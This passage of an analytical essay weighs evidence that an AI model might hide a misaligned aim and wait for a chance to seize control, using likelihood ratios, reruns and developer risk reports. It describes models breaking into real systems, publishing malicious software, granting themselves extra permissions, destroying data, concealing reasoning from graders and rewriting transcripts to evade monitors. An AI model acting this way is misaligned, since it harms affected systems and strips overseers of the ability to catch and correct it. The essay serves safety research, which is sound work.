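Now suppose people find a passage in which the model reasons that it should behave until it has a better opportunity to take control. If the chance of finding such a passage in a year is 5% for a waiting model and 0.05% for other models, the ratio is 100, and the probability that this model is waiting rises from 5% to 84%. But language models are trained on many stories about scheming AIs and might imitate them. If that raises the chance for other models to 1%, the ratio falls to 5 and the probability rises only to 21%.

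### What would tell the explanations apart?

Reasoning about waiting is the most direct sign, but its absence is much weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, expresses little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is complete and accurate. If a lapsing model writes down its plan 30% of the time, finding no such text lowers the odds of a lapse by only 30%.

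Anthropic makes a weaker claim, that a model probably can't do much step-by-step thinking about a topic that never appears in its written reasoning. Written reasoning helps models with hard tasks because each step can build on the last. Without it, a complicated hidden plan would be harder, but a model may not need it for a plan as simple as doing the assigned work for now.

A second sign is that attempts cluster in high-stakes runs. Suppose one run in 1,000 gives a model access to something useful for lasting power, such as its own weights or the settings of its monitors. If 20 attempts were unrelated to the stakes, the chance of two or more falling in those runs would be about 1 in 5,000. However, such runs may also involve harder tasks and more access restrictions, so a fair comparison would use equally difficult runs that offer nothing of lasting value.

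Concealment is good evidence that a model has aims beyond its task only if hiding doesn't help with that task. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about hiding its actions from a grader and left that reasoning out of its written notes. This is worrying, but a model that is only pursuing a good score would also have reason to fool a grader. It would be harder to explain hidden access the same way if the model kept it after finishing its task.

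Investigators can also change the situation and see whether the behavior changes. Anthropic did this with the run in which Mythos 5 published malicious software. In July, the company had described its incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that interpretation and concluded that it had relied too heavily on what a model claimed to believe.

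Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results that the original run had received, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognized about 1% as signs of the real internet.

The researchers then edited the record at several points and let the model continue:

| Change | What the model did |
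|---|---|
| Stronger hints that the target was real | Acknowledged this more often, but continued about as often |
| A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the software by the original route, though it looked for a simulated route in 22% of reruns |
| A reminder of the task's limits, as the last thing it read | Stopped 90% of the time |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped 40% of the time |

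This behavior looks more like excessive focus on the task than a hidden plan. The model stopped when the limit was clear and immediate, but within a few turns it was no longer taking that limit into account. Anthropic calls the two faults recklessness and biased reasoning, and found no sign that the model had goals beyond its assigned task.

If a model is holding back and waiting but sometimes lapses, its behavior should depend most on evidence about who is watching. The closest test here looked only at the model's answers. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions, and 27% of the time when told that the question was private and no operator would read the answer. The effect is modest, and training that rewards making a good impression could produce it even if the model has no long-term aim.

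Reruns also help us avoid reading too much into one good choice. The unreleased research model that stopped when it realized its target was real continued the attack in most reruns from nearby points, so its restraint may have been luck.

### How much does silence count for?

Silence tells against a waiting model only if such a model would probably have given itself away. With N runs, an attempt rate of p and a chance d that people notice each attempt, the chance of silence is about e^(−Npd). If an aligned model would always be silent, and we start with a 10% belief in a waiting model, the results are:

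| Expected sightings from a waiting model (N × p × d) | Chance that it stays silent | Belief in a waiting model after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 37% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.55% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0005% |

Nobody knows p for a waiting model. Suppose we split our 10% belief in a waiting model evenly between one that lapses once in a million runs and one that lapses once in a trillion. After a billion runs in which people would notice 1% of attempts, the first would have produced ten sightings on average and the second almost none. Silence all but rules out the first, which lowers our total belief to 5.3%, but it barely changes our belief in the second.

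Further silence adds little evidence after that point. At a billion runs a day, the more consistent model would take about 190 years to reach a 50% chance of having revealed itself. The silence so far makes it less likely that a model is waiting, but if there is one, it is now almost certainly the kind people are least able to catch.

The silence also has to concern the relevant kind of misbehavior. In 2026, agents have broken into real systems at several companies, but no one has found a clear attempt by a deployed model to serve a hidden long-term aim. For that kind of attempt, N should include only the runs in which a waiting model might think it had something to gain.

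### Do developers argue from a lack of incidents?

Anthropic (2025) judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not completely negligible. Its February 2026 reports, *Sabotage Risk Report* and *Risk Report*, both list experience with earlier models as one of the grounds for the company's expectations.

According to the April update, Anthropic believed that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were too poor at hiding things to conceal a consistent misaligned goal across so much use. If any had held such a goal, people should have seen warning signs. They had seen none, so Anthropic concluded that its training probably doesn't tend to produce such goals.

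Anthropic also describes an exception, in which a model might decide that it must not be caught, and then do nothing or act only in ways that would go unnoticed for many months. Its good record would then not be sufficient evidence of alignment. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and weaker models, because it expected any model that tried this to have failures along the way.

So the argument depends on how badly models keep secrets, and the tests mostly show that they do so badly. When researchers gave recent Claude models a secret password and had another model question them at length, none could protect it reliably. In SHADE-Arena, where a model has to complete a hidden side task while a monitor watches, earlier models succeeded in about 0% of runs with long written reasoning, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 3.8%.

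These results are weaker evidence about a model that chooses when to act. When researchers told Mythos Preview to act only when confident of escaping notice, it attempted only one of the SHADE-Arena tasks, but about 35% of its attempts at that task succeeded undetected. Being selective can reduce both the number of attempts and the share that people notice. Anthropic warns that this may have been a coincidence, because the same instruction lowered the success rate in another test.

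The researchers also asked models to take a harmless action at a fixed low rate. In realistic settings without an obvious source of randomness, every model's rate fell to zero. This is reassuring about a model that wants to misbehave too rarely for testers to notice, but not about one that only wants to wait, because never acting is its goal.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), an outside review, also relied partly on the absence of major incidents. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but said METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been publicly deployed for weeks without one. METR was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 was incapable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

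METR also complained that Anthropic never specified how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave before the evidence counted for or against a dangerous goal. Without even a rough answer, readers can't estimate a likelihood ratio, so they can agree about every incident and still disagree about what the record shows.

When Anthropic and METR wrote their assessments, neither knew about the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic discovered only in August. The break-in shows that serious misbehavior could go unnoticed in the company's own records while people were reassured by not having seen any. METR's remark about public deployment was still correct, and the break-in looks like recklessness rather than a lapse by a model biding its time.

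Finding such a case can rightly raise our belief in a waiting model even if the case has nothing to do with one. Suppose we had expected three sightings from a waiting model, so that silence had lowered our belief from 10% to 0.55%. If we then learn that d is only a tenth of what we thought, we should have expected only 0.3 sightings, and the same silence should lower our belief only to 7.6%.

Anthropic made a smaller change of this kind in its August report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because of uncertainty.

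### When is a weak model's attempt evidence about a strong one?

Suppose people catch an older, weaker model in an unmistakable plot, while the strongest model has done nothing similar. The plot is evidence about the strongest model to the extent that the same cause is at work in both.

Let r be the chance that whatever gave the weak model its aim also gave the strong model a hidden aim. If we would otherwise put the chance of the strong model having a hidden aim at 5%, our new estimate is r + (1 − r) × 5%, which is 14.5% if r is 10% and 52.5% if r is 50%.

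The strong model's own silence may provide little evidence. If r is 50% and a strong waiting model would produce only 0.1 sightings on average, silence lowers the estimate from 52.5% to 50%. The weak model was caught partly because it was weak, so we shouldn't expect a stronger model with the same aim to be caught as easily.

Models from one company have much in common. Anthropic started Mythos Preview's behavior training with written reasoning from earlier Claude models, which had learned from even earlier ones. Some of those early models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A habit could pass from model to model this way even if nobody has rewarded it recently.

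Mistakes in training can spread in the same way. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error let the software that assigned rewards see the model's reasoning. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If it turned out to have led one of these models to hide its aims, there would be immediate reason to suspect the others of doing the same.

But models become less similar with each change in scale and training. Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with earlier models when it assessed Mythos Preview, because the jump in ability was larger than between previous releases. METR thought even the change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was too big for the older model's behavior to give strong assurance about the newer one, and asked for experiments showing that changes of that size leave alignment intact.

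The models also behave differently. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time. Using Mythos 5 to predict the newer models' rate would have produced a far too high estimate, though an older, more cautious model could lead to one that is too low.

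The cause of an attempt also affects what it implies about a stronger model. If a weak model mistook a real company for a fictional one, a stronger model may not make that mistake. If the weak model knew the company was real and went ahead because its training had rewarded results regardless of how it got them, greater ability would not remove the cause. A hidden long-term aim would be the most worrying cause, because a stronger model could pursue the same aim with more skill.

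For a model from another company, r should usually be lower. It won't be zero, since companies train on much of the same public text and reward models for many of the same tasks.

### Would people recognize a warning?

A likelihood ratio helps only if people are willing to apply it. titotal, whose simulation has the most overconfident AI attack first, expects people to find a series of steadily stronger attacks hard to ignore. In titotal's illustrative story, people dismiss the first escaped AIs as bad malware. Later attacks kill people, and after an AI releases a virus that kills several thousand, the major powers agree to ban further development. titotal points out that the attacks of September 11, 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades.

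In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Gwern doubts that people would count the early events as warnings at all. A warning shot, by definition, does no great harm, so an early attempt by an AI will look amateurish or even endearing, like a small child threatening to kill someone. Developers patch the behavior, the public gets used to it, and the next case no longer seems new. People who promise to worry once there is a warning shot haven't committed to being convinced by any particular event.

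People can also take a near miss as reassurance. Gwern's example is that some people treat every narrowly avoided nuclear launch in the Cold War as proof that the danger was exaggerated. Industrial accidents often begin similarly, when small faults cause no immediate harm and staff conclude that the faults are safe to ignore. Eventually, several faults coincide.

Some of this reclassifying is correct. An incident that task-driven and well-behaved models would often produce is weak evidence of a waiting model, however alarming it sounds. But it is a mistake to treat weak evidence as no evidence each time. Suppose ten independent incidents each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of a waiting model. One of them would raise a belief of 5% to only 7.3%. All ten would raise it to 75%, but someone who dismissed them one by one would still be at 5%.

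The incidents have to be independent, though. Ten reports of the same training fault are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, and anyone who multiplied them as if they were independent would be much too confident.

*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to defeat humanity wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that serves as a warning will almost certainly come from a much weaker AI. People may then draw a lesson that has nothing to do with stronger AI. If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping with a bioweapon, for example, AI companies could argue that a smarter chatbot would have seen through the trick.

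The page also gives reasons to doubt that a large shock would produce a sensible response. The possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory didn't lead countries to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. After September 11, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. So a shock may produce a strong response, as titotal expects, but its form may depend on which plans people already have.

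What happened in 2026 partly contradicts Gwern. Anthropic first treated its incidents as something close to operational failures, but instead of explaining the warning away, it investigated and decided that they showed real misalignment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company promised an in-depth analysis of both its own incidents and the one AISI had reported, and it later gave METR wide access for an independent investigation.

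The practical consequences fit Gwern's account better. Anthropic's risk rating moved by one step, and Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. Whether that response was too small depends on the likelihood ratios. This is another reason for developers to write down in advance what they would expect to see from each kind of model, since such predictions are much harder to reinterpret afterwards.

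### Do fixes remove the problem or only the sightings?

When developers catch misbehavior, they usually train against it. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, tells a fictional story about where this might lead. AIs sometimes steal money, and companies penalize them when they are caught. The AIs learn to avoid thefts that people are likely to discover and to look for ones that nobody will ever notice. One character points to a chart showing a steep drop in incidents as proof of safety, and another replies that the AIs may just have become more patient.

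Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on doping because he hid his drug use unusually well.

The chart can't settle the argument. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, 90 clumsy and ten careful, and people notice 80% of the clumsy ones and 1% of the careful ones, or about 72 in total. If training eliminates the clumsy attempts, sightings fall to about 0.1. If it makes the clumsy attempts careful instead, sightings fall to 1. The problem seems to have vanished in both cases, but in the second the model makes as many attempts as before.

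There is some evidence that pressure from monitors can teach models to conceal misbehavior. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview training transcripts in which a monitor had reliably caught a model cheating, and asked it to rewrite them to make the cheating harder to detect. With one try, it never got a cheat below the level the company would treat as a severe problem. With up to 50 tries and access to the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded for about 40% of the transcripts. Nobody trained the model to do this, but training against a monitor would provide the same kind of feedback.

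Anthropic tries not to train against its monitors or the model's reasoning, but it hasn't always succeeded. The company doesn't know whether the error that exposed reasoning to the reward software helped make Mythos Preview better at keeping secrets. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi (2026), lists further exposure of reasoning to grading pressure among the problems from the company's August report.

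The best evidence on the other side comes from how Anthropic fixed a fault in Mythos Preview. Early versions sometimes gave themselves extra permissions or destroyed data to get past an obstacle. Anthropic added training tasks that penalized this and offered no reward for finishing the work, so the model would gain nothing from a sneakier version of the same behavior. The company deliberately made these tasks unlike its tests and the internal jobs where the worst cases had occurred. All the severe incidents Anthropic found involved versions that predated its most effective fixes.

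We would expect this if the model had learned a general lesson, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that had learned to hide such behavior everywhere would also produce fewer incidents. IST notes that Anthropic called the final model greatly improved but didn't think that reckless and deceptive behavior had completely disappeared.

Later models give mixed results. Mythos 5 committed the most serious of the break-ins, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment that severe. The lower rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are encouraging, as is a finding that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. But the new models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the results don't show what they would do if they believed the target was real.

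Trying one fix after another makes a hidden fault more likely. Suppose 30% of possible fixes cure a fault, 10% only hide it, and 60% visibly fail. A developer who tries one fix has a 10% chance of hiding the fault. A developer who keeps trying until the misbehavior disappears has a 25% chance, because they reject only the fixes that visibly fail.

To reduce this risk, Anthropic keeps its outermost monitoring separate from the tests it uses to develop fixes. For subtler problems, it applies a fix only when it is confident that it understands the cause. It spent several months on a fix for blackmail by its agents, and it has left some other behaviors, such as whistleblowing, alone because it hasn't investigated them thoroughly enough.
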